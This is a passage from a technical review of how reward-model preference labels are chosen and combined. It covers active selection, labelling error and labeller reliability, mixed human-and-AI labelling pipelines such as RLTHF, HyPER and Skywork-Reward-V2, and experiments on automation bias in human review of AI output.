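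The clearest gain comes from Zhao and Jun, who tested the simple version of their rule on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset. Crowdworkers had labelled the data by choosing the better of two replies in conversations with Anthropic's models. The rule selected 50 comparisons at a time, and the results are averages over 50 random splits of the data. Models trained on its selections predicted held-out human choices more accurately than models trained on comparisons chosen at random or by four other rules. The paper shows learning curves but doesn't report how many labels the rule saved.

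An earlier version of the paper also reported gains on two other datasets, Nectar and UltraFeedback. Both contain judgements by AI models, so these gains aren't further evidence about people.

D-optimal design did well at first and then improved slowly, which Zhao and Jun attribute to the fact that it doesn't use the labels it has collected. The rule that picks comparisons with predictions closest to 50% started slowly but eventually came close to Zhao and Jun's own rule. If people's mistakes on close comparisons had been severe enough to ruin that rule, it shouldn't have come so close.

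The better result may be due to the reward model, a single linear layer on top of a frozen language model. Its uncertainty is much easier to calculate than that of the fully trained networks in Gleave and Irving's ensemble. But good uncertainty estimates may not be enough, since Zhou and Biyik's helped with simulated labels but not with labels from the crowd. The studies also differ in task and in the number of labels, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

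### What replay leaves out

Replayed labels include the mistakes people made, which is an advantage over simulation. But people gave those labels while working through a random sequence of comparisons. If they saw only comparisons that a rule had selected as difficult, they might slow down, tire or start guessing. Replay would miss these effects, including the extra time per label. Gleave and Irving assume that comparing two summaries takes five minutes. At that rate, 100,000 comparisons would take one person more than four years of full-time work, so even a small change in the time per label matters.

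Gleave and Irving point out that replay can also underestimate how much selection helps, because the rule can only pick from existing pairs, and new pairs might be more informative.

A live test would give one group of labellers the selected comparisons and another group random ones, and record the hours each group worked. None of the four studies did this. Christiano and colleagues used live contractors, but only with their selection rule.

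### Mistakes on close comparisons

People make some mistakes that the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't predict, for example when a persuasive answer misleads them. Suppose a labeller forms a preference as the formula predicts but then, with probability $e$, records the opposite answer. If $p$ is the chance of preferring the first response, the chance of recording it is

$$q=e+(1-2e)\,p.$$

The Fisher information that this answer gives about the gap in reward is the square of the rate at which $q$ changes with the gap, divided by the variance of the answer:

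$$\frac{(1-2e)^2\,p^2(1-p)^2}{q(1-q)}.$$

For a near-even comparison, $p$ and $q$ are both close to one half, so the expression is about $(1-2e)^2/4$. Without flips it would be about $1/4$, so flips multiply the information by roughly $(1-2e)^2$. This factor is 0.81 if 5% of answers are flipped and 0.16, about a fifth as much, if 30% are.

For example, when two responses differ in reward by 0.2, people prefer the better one 55% of the time. The recorded labels favour it 54.5% of the time if 5% of them are flipped, and 52% if 30% are flipped. Distinguishing these rates from an even split by two standard errors takes about 490 labels with 5% flips and 2,500 with 30%.

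A selection rule saves labels only if it more than makes up for this loss. Suppose a rule finds near-even comparisons whose features differ twice as much as those in a random near-even comparison. Without labelling errors, each selected label would be worth four times as much as a random one. But if selection also raises the flip rate from 5% to 30%, each selected label is worth only about 0.8 of a random one.

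The argument holds only if mistakes are more common on the selected comparisons. If the flip rate were 5% everywhere, close comparisons would lose the least information, 19%, while a comparison with a gap of 2.4 would lose 43%. The loss would be larger at the wider gap because a rare unexpected label from a reliable labeller is very informative, and flips make such labels untrustworthy.

The increase in practice may be smaller than from 5% to 30%. In the summarisation project described earlier, researchers agreed with each other on about 80% of the easiest comparisons and 65% of the hardest. If two people would always agree except for independent flips, their rate of agreement $A$ is related to the flip rate by

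$$(1-2e)^2=2A-1.$$

The factor would then be 0.6 for the easiest comparisons and half that, 0.3, for the hardest. The corresponding flip rates, about 11% and 23%, are upper limits because some of the disagreement was surely a matter of taste. Hurried contractors may flip labels more often than researchers do.

Comparisons that are hard for the reward model aren't always hard for people. The three reward models in the earlier example disagreed about the tax question, but an accountant might see the mistake in one of the answers immediately. Selection with human labels should work best on comparisons like this.

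Most labellers make some of the same mistakes. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and produced a model that copied the first sentences of each article. The project's researchers attributed this to hurried labellers, who preferred copied text because it was easy to check for accuracy. An ensemble trained on such labels would consistently score copied text highly, so disagreement among its models wouldn't reveal the problem.

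### Repeated labels and ties

One remedy for mistakes is to ask several people about the same comparison. If three people judge a near-even comparison independently, their answers carry three times as much information as one answer. It is better to train on all three answers than on the majority vote alone, which carries only 2.25 times as much information as one answer. This is because, as the gap between the two responses changes, the probability that the majority prefers a given response changes 1.5 times as fast as the probability that a single person does, and information grows with the square of this rate.

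Labelling one comparison three times is also no better for the reward model than labelling three equally informative comparisons once each, which would cover a wider range of examples. Repeat labels are mainly useful for measuring how often labellers disagree, and so for judging which comparisons and labellers to trust.

Developers can also let people declare a tie. Someone who sees no difference between two responses would otherwise have to guess, and a guess looks the same in the data as a considered preference. With ties, developers can train the reward model to give the two responses similar scores. Standard DPO requires a winner, however, so developers who use it often discard ties. If their selection rule favours close comparisons, much of the labelling budget would then go to labels they discard.

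### Estimating each labeller's reliability

When several people label the same comparison, developers can estimate how reliable each person is. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) did this for MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by several people from a pool of 227. The method assumes that every comparison has a hidden true answer, which is the first response, the second or a tie. It starts from rough guesses and alternates between two steps.

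1. For each labeller, estimate how often they give each of the three answers when the true answer is the first response, when it is the second, and when it is a tie.
2. For each comparison, use these rates to recalculate the probability of each true answer from the votes.

Suppose two labellers who are right 60% of the time choose response A, and one who is right 90% of the time chooses B. Ignoring ties, the two votes for A multiply A's odds by $1.5\times1.5=2.25$, and the vote for B multiplies B's odds by 9. The odds are therefore $9/2.25=4$ to 1 in favour of B, although the majority chose A.

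This method classed 29% of comparisons as ties, compared with 12% when votes counted equally. Huang and colleagues dropped the ties and gave more weight in DPO to comparisons on which reliable labellers agreed. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6% to 38.3%. Removing the comparisons about which labellers had said they were least confident raised it only to 36.1%. An AI judge decides these win rates, and its standards may differ from the labellers'.

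Reliability estimates need many labels per person. On MultiPref, the average reliability score was 0.65, and scores below 0.4 belonged mainly to people who had labelled very few comparisons. A second dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its labellers, so the team treated each position in the list of answers as if it were a person. Results improved in most tests there too, but the scores for these positions can't be estimates of any individual's reliability.

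The method doesn't choose which comparisons to label. Combining it with active selection would require many people to judge some comparisons, to estimate reliability, and few people to judge others, so that more comparisons can be labelled.

### Telling mistakes from legitimate disagreement

Assuming that each comparison has a single true answer is reasonable when labellers are checking facts, but much less so when they are choosing between a blunt answer and a gentle one. Suppose most labellers prefer short answers and one person consistently prefers long ones. The method would estimate that short answers are usually the true winners and that this person usually picks the loser. It would then count this person's vote for a long answer as evidence for the short one. The calculation would have this effect even though Huang and colleagues say that the hidden answer is a statistical summary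 and isn't meant to impose one correct answer.

Asking the same person the same question again, after enough time to forget the first answer, helps to separate the two. Mistakes make people contradict themselves, whereas a stable difference in values makes them contradict each other. Suppose people repeat their own earlier answer 90% of the time, but two different people agree only 70% of the time. If the mistakes are independent flips, the first figure implies a flip rate of about 5%. Let $a$ be the chance that two people's considered preferences match. Then

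$$0.7=0.9a+0.1(1-a),$$

so $a$ is 75%. Even if nobody made a mistake, two people would disagree on a quarter of the comparisons. Better instructions, more careful labellers or a majority vote wouldn't make that disagreement a mistake.

Discussion is another test, but its results are harder to interpret. The summarisation researchers' high agreement after discussion suggests that many of their earlier disagreements were oversights, but some researchers may have just given way to others.

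This distinction affects which labels are worth collecting. Further labels add little when labellers split evenly because the comparison is confusing. But if half of them want formal answers and half don't, the split reveals a choice the developer has to make, such as whether to train the model to adapt to each user. Zhou and Biyik mention methods that can represent several groups of preferences, but expect them to be slower. These methods would probably also need more labels, because the model has to learn each group's preferences partly from that group's own members.

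### Choosing the labeller and the comparison together

If labellers differ in reliability, a selection method can also choose who answers each question. Zhao and Jun describe one such method, from *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which uses D-optimal design and accounts for each labeller's expertise.

The Fisher information formula shows what such a method would do. Suppose each labeller has a known reliability $\beta$ that multiplies the gap in reward, as in the extended Bradley-Terry formula. In the one-feature example used earlier, where the gap equals the feature difference $z$, a label gives information

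$$\beta^2z^2\,p(1-p), \qquad p=\sigma(\beta z).$$

| Gap $z$ | Unreliable labeller ($\beta=0.5$) | Average labeller ($\beta=1$) | Reliable labeller ($\beta=2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 2.4 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.19 |

On the closest comparison, the reliable labeller's answer provides about 15 times as much information as the unreliable labeller's. On the comparison with the widest gap, the unreliable labeller's answer provides more, because the reliable labeller's is almost certain in advance. Sending every comparison to the reliable labeller would therefore be a mistake. If each labeller can judge one of two comparisons, with gaps of 1 and 2.4, giving the closer one to the reliable labeller yields 0.68 units of information in total, while the opposite assignment yields 0.25.

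If the reliable labeller is an expert who charges ten times as much as the other labeller, the expert's label is better value at a gap of 0.2 but not at a gap of 1, because there it is worth only seven times as much.

The table also assumes that $\beta$ is known. In practice, a method would have to estimate it from a limited number of repeated labels. Because a person's reliability can vary by topic, developers would need a separate estimate for each topic, based on even fewer labels.

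Differences in labellers' values cause a more serious problem here than in a fixed dataset. Someone with unusual but consistent preferences would get a low $\beta$ and receive fewer of the close comparisons, where their answers would have affected the reward model most. The method would then collect less of the evidence that could show their $\beta$ was too low. Assigning some comparisons at random would preserve that evidence. So would measuring reliability by how consistently people repeat their own answers instead of how often they agree with others.

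## Pipelines that divide labelling between people and AI

In a mixed pipeline, AI labels most of the comparisons and people label or check the rest. At Lambert's prices of a dollar per human label and a cent per AI label, labelling 10,000 comparisons costs $1,090 if people label 1,000 and AI labels the others, compared with $10,000 if people label them all. The new risk is that the reward model trains on AI labels that may be wrong. Most of the selection methods described so far avoid this because they leave the comparisons that people don't label out of training.

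### HyPER: predicting where a human label helps

*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the division of labour as a prediction problem. Its four-step router, HyPER, learns from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons. Prolific crowdworkers and GPT-4 each labelled every comparison. Huang and colleagues later used the same dataset to estimate labellers' reliability.

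1. Create many mixed versions of the dataset, each with human labels for some comparisons and GPT-4 labels for the others.
2. Train a reward model on each version and test it on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2.
3. Describe each version by counting the human-labelled comparisons with certain features, such as a long prompt or two similar responses. Fit a quadratic formula that predicts the RewardBench score from these counts.
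4. For a new dataset, generate many possible divisions between people and AI, predict the score of each without training anything, and choose the best.

The quadratic formula allows for diminishing returns. Suppose $n$ human labels on one kind of prompt change the predicted score by $0.004n-0.000001n^2$. The first 1,000 labels then add three points and the next 1,000 add one. Further labels lower the predicted score, so the router would stop sending that kind of prompt to people after 2,000 labels.

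Miranda (2024) reports in *Hybrid preferences*, a blog post from the research institute Ai2, that a mix with about 37% human labels beat the all-human version of MultiPref. Reward models trained on the chosen mixes did 7 to 13% better on RewardBench than those trained on human or AI labels alone. The advantage was 2 to 3% when the models picked the best of several responses on other benchmarks.

Human labels helped most on prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or were moderately complex. Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need a human label, while very complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for AI.

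Real people labelled the data, but they finished before the router ran, so this was another replay experiment. The main results compare the mix with all-human and all-AI labelling, so they don't separate the benefit of good routing from the benefit of mixing two sources with different faults. HyPER chooses its mix to score well on RewardBench, so the 2 to 3% gain on other benchmarks is probably the better guide to what a developer can expect.

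### RLTHF: finding AI labels that are probably wrong

HyPER can only learn from a dataset that people have already labelled in full. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) start with AI labels alone and look for the ones that need correcting.

1. GPT-4o labels every comparison, following a short description of the task and of what makes a response good.
2. The team trains a reward model on these labels. For each comparison, they compute the score of the response GPT-4o chose minus the score of the other one, and sort the comparisons by this gap.
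3. A large positive gap means that the label fits the general pattern, so they keep it. A strongly negative gap means that the reward model contradicts a label it was trained on, so they flip the label without asking anyone. People label the comparisons just short of that point.
4. The team trains a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels that lie well clear of the doubtful region. Then they sort again.
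5. After several rounds, the final reward model labels the whole dataset.

They tested this on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, which has 161,000 comparisons, and on 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. To concentrate the human labels, they ran the rounds on a random quarter of each dataset. Human labels for 6% of the Anthropic data, about 9,700 comparisons, raised the reward model's accuracy on test data from 74.7% to 89.6%. For the summaries, human labels for 7% of the data raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%.

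The team then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on each set of labels with DPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged how often each trained model's responses beat those of the model before DPO.

| Labels used | Win rate, Anthropic data | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human, after correction | 55.7% | 60.2% |
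| All human, as recorded | 51.0% | 59.4% |

Xu and colleagues took the human labels for this experiment from existing datasets instead of collecting new ones, and corrected them with a reward model first. They trained the model on all the recorded labels, then flipped those that conflicted with its predictions, which were 25% of the Anthropic labels and 20% of the summary labels. They used the corrected labels as the ground truth in every test. They explain that they made the corrections because people's mistakes tend to fall among the hard comparisons that RLTHF sends for labelling, and would spread through later rounds.

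That is a reasonable way to isolate the method, but live labellers would make these mistakes. The corrected labels are also easier for a reward model to learn, because a reward model helped produce them. The 6% figure is therefore closer to a result with a simulated labeller than to one with people.

It's also unclear how much of RLTHF's gain comes from choosing the right comparisons. In tests on the Anthropic data with GPT-4o mini as the AI labeller, accuracy after five rounds was 87.7%. When the human labels weren't repeated and doubtful AI labels weren't removed, it was 75.8%, about the same as the 75.7% with no human labels. The random baseline, as the paper describes it, just adds human labels to the AI ones. Some of RLTHF's lead over it may therefore come from those two steps, which a developer could combine with random selection.

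### Skywork-Reward-V2: using a small verified set to guide AI labellers

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these projects, used live annotators. The team collected 40 million comparisons from public datasets and tried to identify which of the existing labels to trust. Over 99% of the comparisons included AI-written text.

1. People verify the labels of a small set of comparisons. They may use search engines and language models, but have to make the final judgement themselves.
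2. The team trains a reward model on AI-labelled comparisons and tests it on the human-verified set.
3. For each verified comparison, let $p$ be the probability that the reward model gives to the response people preferred. The team retrieves eight similar unverified comparisons if $p$ is 50% or less, and otherwise $8(1-p)$, rounded up. A comparison with $p$ at 60% brings in four others, and one with $p$ at 95% brings in one.
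4. Several language models label the retrieved comparisons and combine their votes. Their instructions include similar human-verified comparisons as examples.
5. After eight rounds, reward models and AI judges filter the remaining tens of millions without further human work. One of the reward models learns only from human-verified data.

The project employed fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the researchers, for about nine months. Each comparison took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost 10 to 70 cents. Liu and colleagues put the number of human-verified comparisons below 500,000, but their stated pace of 2,000 to 3,000 a week suggests about 100,000. Either way, people verified less than 2% of the 26 million comparisons in the final dataset.

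The best reward model trained on that dataset, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

The team also ran the eight rounds without any human guidance, using an early version of the data.

| Treatment of the public data | Average score, AI only | Average score, with human guidance |
|---|---|---|
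| Doubtful comparisons removed | 74.2 | 79.0 |
| Doubtful comparisons removed, and labels judged wrong flipped | 74.5 | 83.0 |

The untreated data gave 72.2. Flipping labels helped a great deal with human guidance but hardly at all without it. This is the strongest evidence from the four projects that a small number of human labels can make a large number of AI labels more useful. The experiment doesn't test step three separately, so it doesn't show whether using the reward model's errors to pick comparisons works better than picking them at random.

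A "human label" here means the judgement of a person with a lot of help from AI. In an experiment on the first round, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. This may not be a real effect, since the batches of data differed by up to 0.6 points to begin with. When annotators also had AI-written notes on what the user probably wanted, the gain was 1.1 points, and when they had search engines and language models as well, it was 3.2.

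The annotators prioritized comparisons with an objective answer and little controversy, and discarded those they couldn't decide. The method therefore offers little guidance on questions where people disagree about what makes a good answer.

Liu and colleagues also compared 31 open reward models and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 often brought no improvement on newer benchmarks. This is another reason to be cautious about HyPER's larger figure.

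### CoAct: checking answers that are consistent but unfamiliar

RLTHF looks for AI labels that don't fit the general pattern, so it can miss a mistake that the AI makes every time. In *COACT*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) try to catch some of these consistent mistakes in mathematics and physics problems.

1. The language model answers each problem eight times. A response with the most common final answer counts as the winner and one with the least common answer as the loser.
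2. If at least half the responses share the winning answer, the pair counts as consistent. For physics, the threshold is five out of eight.
3. An outside labeller, called the oracle, checks 300 pairs per round. Half are the least consistent pairs. The others are consistent pairs whose problems look unfamiliar, meaning that the model represents them very differently from problems the oracle has already confirmed it got right.
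4. The other consistent pairs keep the model's own labels, and the other inconsistent ones drop out.
5. The model writes new problems similar to those it solved correctly, and labels its answers to them in the same way. It then trains on everything with a variant of DPO.

The oracle represents a human expert, but no people took part. GPT-5 did the checking and was given the correct answers. Its 300 labels made up 17% to 35% of the training pairs in each round.

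After four rounds, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model solved 43.6% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. It solved 34.6% when 300 oracle labels per round went to random pairs, and 39.4% with the best of three other selection rules. A Qwen model that already solved 88% of the problems finished between 93.6% and 94.8% with all the methods.

The unfamiliarity check did find mistakes, as the oracle rejected over 80% of the consistent pairs it selected in the last round. But the 300 oracle labels were no more useful than those chosen by other rules, and CoAct's lead came from the extra pairs that the model labelled itself. When Xu and colleagues trained the Llama model on CoAct's oracle labels alone, it solved 36.4% of the GSM8K problems, three points below its score with the best rival rule's labels, and it also scored lower on the other two benchmarks.

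### A bound on what AI labels add

Xu and colleagues give a formula for the benefit of adding AI labels to clean ones. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the AI labels are randomly flipped, they count each AI label as $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ of a clean one, the discount for near-even comparisons derived earlier. With $N_c$ clean labels and $N_a$ AI labels, the trained model's shortfall from the best possible model should then shrink by a factor of at least

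$$\sqrt{1+\frac{N_a(1-2\varepsilon)^2}{N_c}}.$$

For example, a dataset might have 1,000 clean labels and 9,000 AI labels. If 20% of the AI labels are wrong, they are as useful as $9{,}000\times0.36=3{,}240$ clean labels, and the factor is $\sqrt{4.24}$, or about 2.1. If 40% are wrong, they are only as useful as 360 clean labels, and the factor is about 1.2. According to the formula, AI labels help as long as they are right more than half the time.

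Xu and colleagues derive an upper limit on the shortfall with clean labels and another for the mixture, then divide one by the other to get the factor. They present the factor as a guarantee, but the ratio of two upper limits doesn't determine which actual shortfall is smaller. If the limits are 10 for clean labels and 5 for the mixture, the actual shortfalls could still be 3 and 4, which would mean the AI labels did harm.

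The discount is also too small for comparisons with a predictable winner. At a reward gap of 2.4, a label with a 20% chance of being flipped keeps about 15% of its information, not the 36% the discount implies, which lowers the factor from 2.1 to 1.5. The proof needs a lower bound on the information in the AI labels, but the step that introduces the discount gives an upper bound.

The most serious problem is the assumption that errors are random. Suppose that in 20% of comparisons, a confident false answer competes with a hesitant correct one. One AI labeller makes random mistakes 20% of the time. Another always picks the confident answer in these comparisons and labels all the others correctly, so it is also wrong 20% of the time. The table shows how both labellers handle these comparisons.

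| Training data | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 clean labels | 200 | 0 | 100% |
| With 9,000 AI labels, random errors | 1,640 | 360 | 82% |
| With 9,000 AI labels, systematic errors | 200 | 1,800 | 10% |

When errors are random, most labels still favour the correct answer, and more labels make the pattern clearer. But a reward model fitted to labels with systematic errors scores the false answer about 2.2 points higher than the correct one. Adding more AI labels makes this worse. With 90,000 of them, the formula gives a factor of 5.8, but only 1% of the labels on these comparisons are correct. Reinforcement learning would then push the language model toward confident false answers, which score well.

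Human labels can't easily outnumber such errors. Even if people used all 1,000 clean labels on difficult comparisons, there would be just as many wrong AI labels on the remaining difficult ones. The developer therefore also has to remove the AI labels on these comparisons.

### When a model's confidence misleads

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, observed this kind of failure when they used reinforcement learning to train a model on mathematics problems, with the model's own majority answer as the answer key. Performance improved at first and then collapsed. When the majority answer is wrong, training rewards the responses that contain it, so the model gives it more often and the answer key becomes less accurate.

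The team then had each method choose 20% of the problems to receive correct answers, and used majority answers for the rest. The correct answers came from the dataset, not from people. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 32.0 with no correct answers and 41.1 with all of them. Choosing problems at random gave 32.2. Ordinary uncertainty rules added almost nothing. Choosing the problems on which the model's answers varied most gave 31.5, and choosing by the average probability of its responses gave 32.7.

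Most of the methods did better when Wang and colleagues trained only on the bought answers and discarded the other 80% of the problems. In these cases the majority answers did more harm than good, although by the CoAct formula, labels that are right more than half the time should never hurt.

CARE chooses which questions to send for human labelling by how much each correct answer would change the training signal. Suppose five of eight responses give the answer 12 and three give 15, so the majority vote rewards the five. If the correct answer is 15, every reward is reversed, and the correction is as large as possible. If none of the eight responses is correct, there is nothing to reward, and the correction is half as large. A human label is therefore most useful when the majority is wrong and some of the minority are right.

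This isn't known in advance, so CARE trains two small classifiers on the answers bought so far. One estimates how likely the majority answer is to be right, and CARE keeps the problems with the highest estimates. The other estimates the size of the correction for each remaining problem, and CARE buys answers for those with the largest estimates. It drops the rest. CARE scored 37.1 with the 4-billion-parameter model. With an 8-billion-parameter model it scored 43.6, close to the 44.6 with all the correct answers. As in RLTHF, leaving out doubtful labels was an important part of the method.

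### AI in the role of the expert

Some pipelines have the same structure but use a stronger AI model in place of a person. In *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a GPT model, which they call the expert, to score about 1,700 responses from a Llama 2 model. They trained a weaker evaluator, also based on Llama 2, on these scores and used it to label about nine times as many comparisons for DPO.

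The trained model improved by only a little over one percentage point on AlpacaEval 2 and on a test of general knowledge. Using the 1,700 expert scores directly, without an evaluator, gained less than 0.1 points. Giving the expert a varied set of responses instead of a random one added 0.3 to 0.6 points on the knowledge test. Most of the benefit thus came from extending the expert's judgements to more data rather than from selecting what the expert saw.

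Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, use the stronger model during reinforcement learning. A reward model trained on human comparisons judges most pairs, but those far from its training data go to a language model that reasons before it decides. This judge is far too slow to assess every pair, but it can be much more accurate on difficult ones. On a test where the worse answer has the more attractive style, DeepSeek-R1 was right 78.9% of the time, while a leading reward model scored 46.6%, below chance.

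The router uses only model uncertainty, because a better judge can't remove label noise. It was significantly more accurate than random routing with the same number of calls to the judge. The routing step didn't involve people, but the same test would suit a pipeline that sends difficult pairs to human experts.

### Costs and blind spots

The four main designs differ in who stood for the human and in how they used those labels.

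| Design | Source of "human" labels | Share of human labels | How comparisons reach the human labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyPER | Crowdworkers, before routing | About 37% | Features that predict a benefit |
| RLTHF | Recorded labels, after correction by a reward model | 6 to 7% | The reward model contradicts the AI label |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Live annotators with AI tools | Under 2% | Objective, uncontroversial cases first |
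| CoAct | GPT-5 with the correct answers | 17 to 35% per round | Answers are inconsistent, or the problem is unfamiliar |

Any bias in the AI labeller can affect thousands of labels, and RLTHF's routing would miss a very consistent one. If GPT-4o always preferred longer answers, a reward model trained on its labels would learn to do the same. The reward gaps would then be large and positive, so RLTHF would keep the labels as trustworthy. Its only safeguard is a human check on a sample of the confident labels that makes up less than 0.1% of the data. CoAct would catch a confident error only if the problem also looked unfamiliar.

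Skywork-Reward-V2 is better protected against a preference for long answers because it tests its reward model against human judgements. This preference would appear as errors on the verified set if that set contained long, poor answers and the annotators' AI tools didn't share the preference. HyPER could also send such cases to people, but only if one of its features happened to identify them.

A router can also cost more than it saves. At a dollar per human label and a cent per AI label, a mix with 37% human labels saves about 62 cents per comparison over using only human labels. HyPER's predictor first needs about 10,000 human-labelled comparisons, which cost at least $10,000, so a developer who had to collect them would break even after about 16,000 further comparisons. Those first labels are also useful training data, so the developer would break even sooner, but training a reward model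 for every mixed version of the dataset takes a lot of computing.

*The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a working e-commerce data labelling system that sends some items to a cheap AI process, some to longer AI reasoning and some to human reviewers. The paper tests the router only with the full set of training labels collected before launch.

When experts are scarce, the number of labelling rounds may matter more than the price. RLTHF did up to four points better when the human labels were collected over several rounds instead of all at once, but even smaller batches brought no clear benefit. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues recommend about two batches, which would fit easily into the weekly deliveries Lambert describes.

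A good router also leaves people with the difficult cases, which may cost more to label. If they cost ten times the average, sending 10% of comparisons to people saves nothing over labelling all of them by hand. Reviewers may also defer to the AI's label if they see it first.

### How few human labels are enough?

One argument for using almost no human labels is that ordinary human labels aren't very good. In the RLTHF experiment, using all the recorded human labels gave a win rate only 1.8 points higher than using GPT-4o's labels on the Anthropic data, and 0.2 points higher on the summaries. With 4,000 test prompts, each win rate has a sampling error of about 0.8 points, so the human labels were at best slightly better, although they cost over a hundred times as much at Lambert's prices. But the responses were judged by an AI model, which may favour the same kinds of response as GPT-4o.

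AI labellers do particularly well where answers can be checked. In the CoAct experiments, GPT-5 was about as useful an oracle when it wasn't given the correct answers as when it was. Liu and colleagues found language models more reliable than their human annotators on mathematics and code, since few people are expert in every branch of either. For some purposes, individual labels seem unnecessary. In DeltaQwen, for example, the larger model's response always counted as the better one.

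The AI labellers have also improved. The annotation tests for Skywork-Reward-V2 initially used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far behind current ones. The team later combined the votes of all their AI judges, including newer models, and the result averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks, about the same as the finished reward model. AI-only labelling with today's models might therefore get well past the 74 or 75 points where it stalled in their experiment.

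The case against rests partly on that stall and the collapse Wang and colleagues observed, and partly on the kind of question involved. When Liu and colleagues relabelled their human-verified data, AI judges without human guidance agreed with the verified label on 75% of objective comparisons and 63% of subjective ones. People without AI tools agreed on 81% and 76%. The verified labels came from people, which favours the human group, but the AI judges were much further behind on subjective questions. Subjective questions also have no answer key, so better reasoning alone may not close the gap.

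Developers need some human labels to measure how accurate the AI labels are. If AI gets 20% of comparisons wrong, a random sample of 400 human labels can estimate that error rate to within about four percentage points. This would cost a few hundred dollars and is worth doing even if none of the human labels are used for training. But the sample would contain only about four comparisons from a topic that makes up 1% of the data. AI could get all of them wrong and the overall error rate would hardly change, so developers have to sample rare but important topics separately.

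## Experiments on how well people review AI output

Many mixed pipelines ask people to check an AI's answers instead of labelling from scratch. This only works if reviewers notice when the AI is wrong. One reason they may miss errors is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it properly. Most experiments on this use tasks such as fact-checking, data extraction and medical diagnosis, where researchers can establish the right answer, so they provide only indirect evidence about preference comparisons, which often have no agreed answer.

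### Suggestions that change the answer key

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers and over 7,000 annotations. In the main part, people read 200 quotes from community discussions in New York about COVID-19 and chose which of 20 themes applied to each. Five people judged each quote in each of four conditions: without help, or with labels suggested by GPT-4 and shown as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or as highlighted options in the form.

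The suggestions didn't save time. People took an average of 54 seconds per quote without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although they spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. People who saw suggestions felt more confident, but they failed the comprehension checks about as often as people who didn't.

People's labels moved much closer to GPT-4's when they saw its suggestions. Without suggestions, a majority of the five people chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, a majority chose 81 to 87%. The unassisted majority applied one theme, that people based their vaccine decisions on data, to 4 quotes, while people who saw text suggestions applied it to 19.

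This shift inflates the AI's measured accuracy if developers use the reviewed labels as the answer key. Schroeder and colleagues measured accuracy with F1, a score of the overlap between two sets of labels. In its basic form, if the AI assigns a theme to $a$ quotes, people assign it to $b$, and $c$ quotes are in both sets, then

$$F_1=\frac{2c}{a+b}.$$

Suppose the AI assigns a theme to 20 quotes, a group of unassisted people also assigns it to 20, and 9 quotes are in both sets. The score is $18/40=0.45$. Compared with this group, a second group that sees the AI's labels accepts 8 more of them and drops 4 labels that the AI didn't assign. The answer key now has 24 quotes, 17 of which match the AI's, so the score rises to $34/44=0.77$ even though the AI's labels haven't changed.

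GPT-4 scored 0.47 on average against labels from people who worked unassisted, and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama 3.1's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison.

Some of the rise may come from the AI catching things that people overlook. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual annotation project, found that a language model sometimes identified examples its annotators had missed. The experiment by Schroeder and colleagues has no independent expert labels, so it can't separate useful reminders from undue influence. Either way, the reviewed labels are a poor test of the AI that suggested them. A developer who uses a few hundred human labels to estimate an AI labeller's error rate has to collect them from people who haven't seen the AI's answers.

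Agreement between reviewers becomes misleading when they see AI suggestions. When the form highlighted GPT-4's labels, 38% of them were chosen by all five reviewers, compared with 8% without suggestions. Methods that estimate reviewers' reliability from how often they agree would give high reliability scores to reviewers who all accepted the same wrong suggestion.

### Which mistakes reviewers notice

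Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures presented as AI extractions from company reports. The researchers had written the AI's suggestions themselves, so they controlled where the errors were. Each person checked ten figures, and the results cover the last seven, four of which were wrong. Participants averaged about 67% accuracy, compared with the 57% they would have scored by rejecting all seven.

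The researchers varied three conditions at random, in all eight combinations:

- whether people who rejected a figure had to enter the correct one
- whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong
- whether the most accurate 10% of participants would receive a bonus of £0.75

Only the first condition made a clear difference. People who had to enter a correct figure rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct suggestions. The effect on overall accuracy is uncertain, because a simple comparison gives 68% when corrections were required and 66% when they weren't, but the difference disappears in the team's regression. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct them. An interface that asks for a written reason only when a reviewer overrules the AI would probably also discourage people from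 disagreeing.

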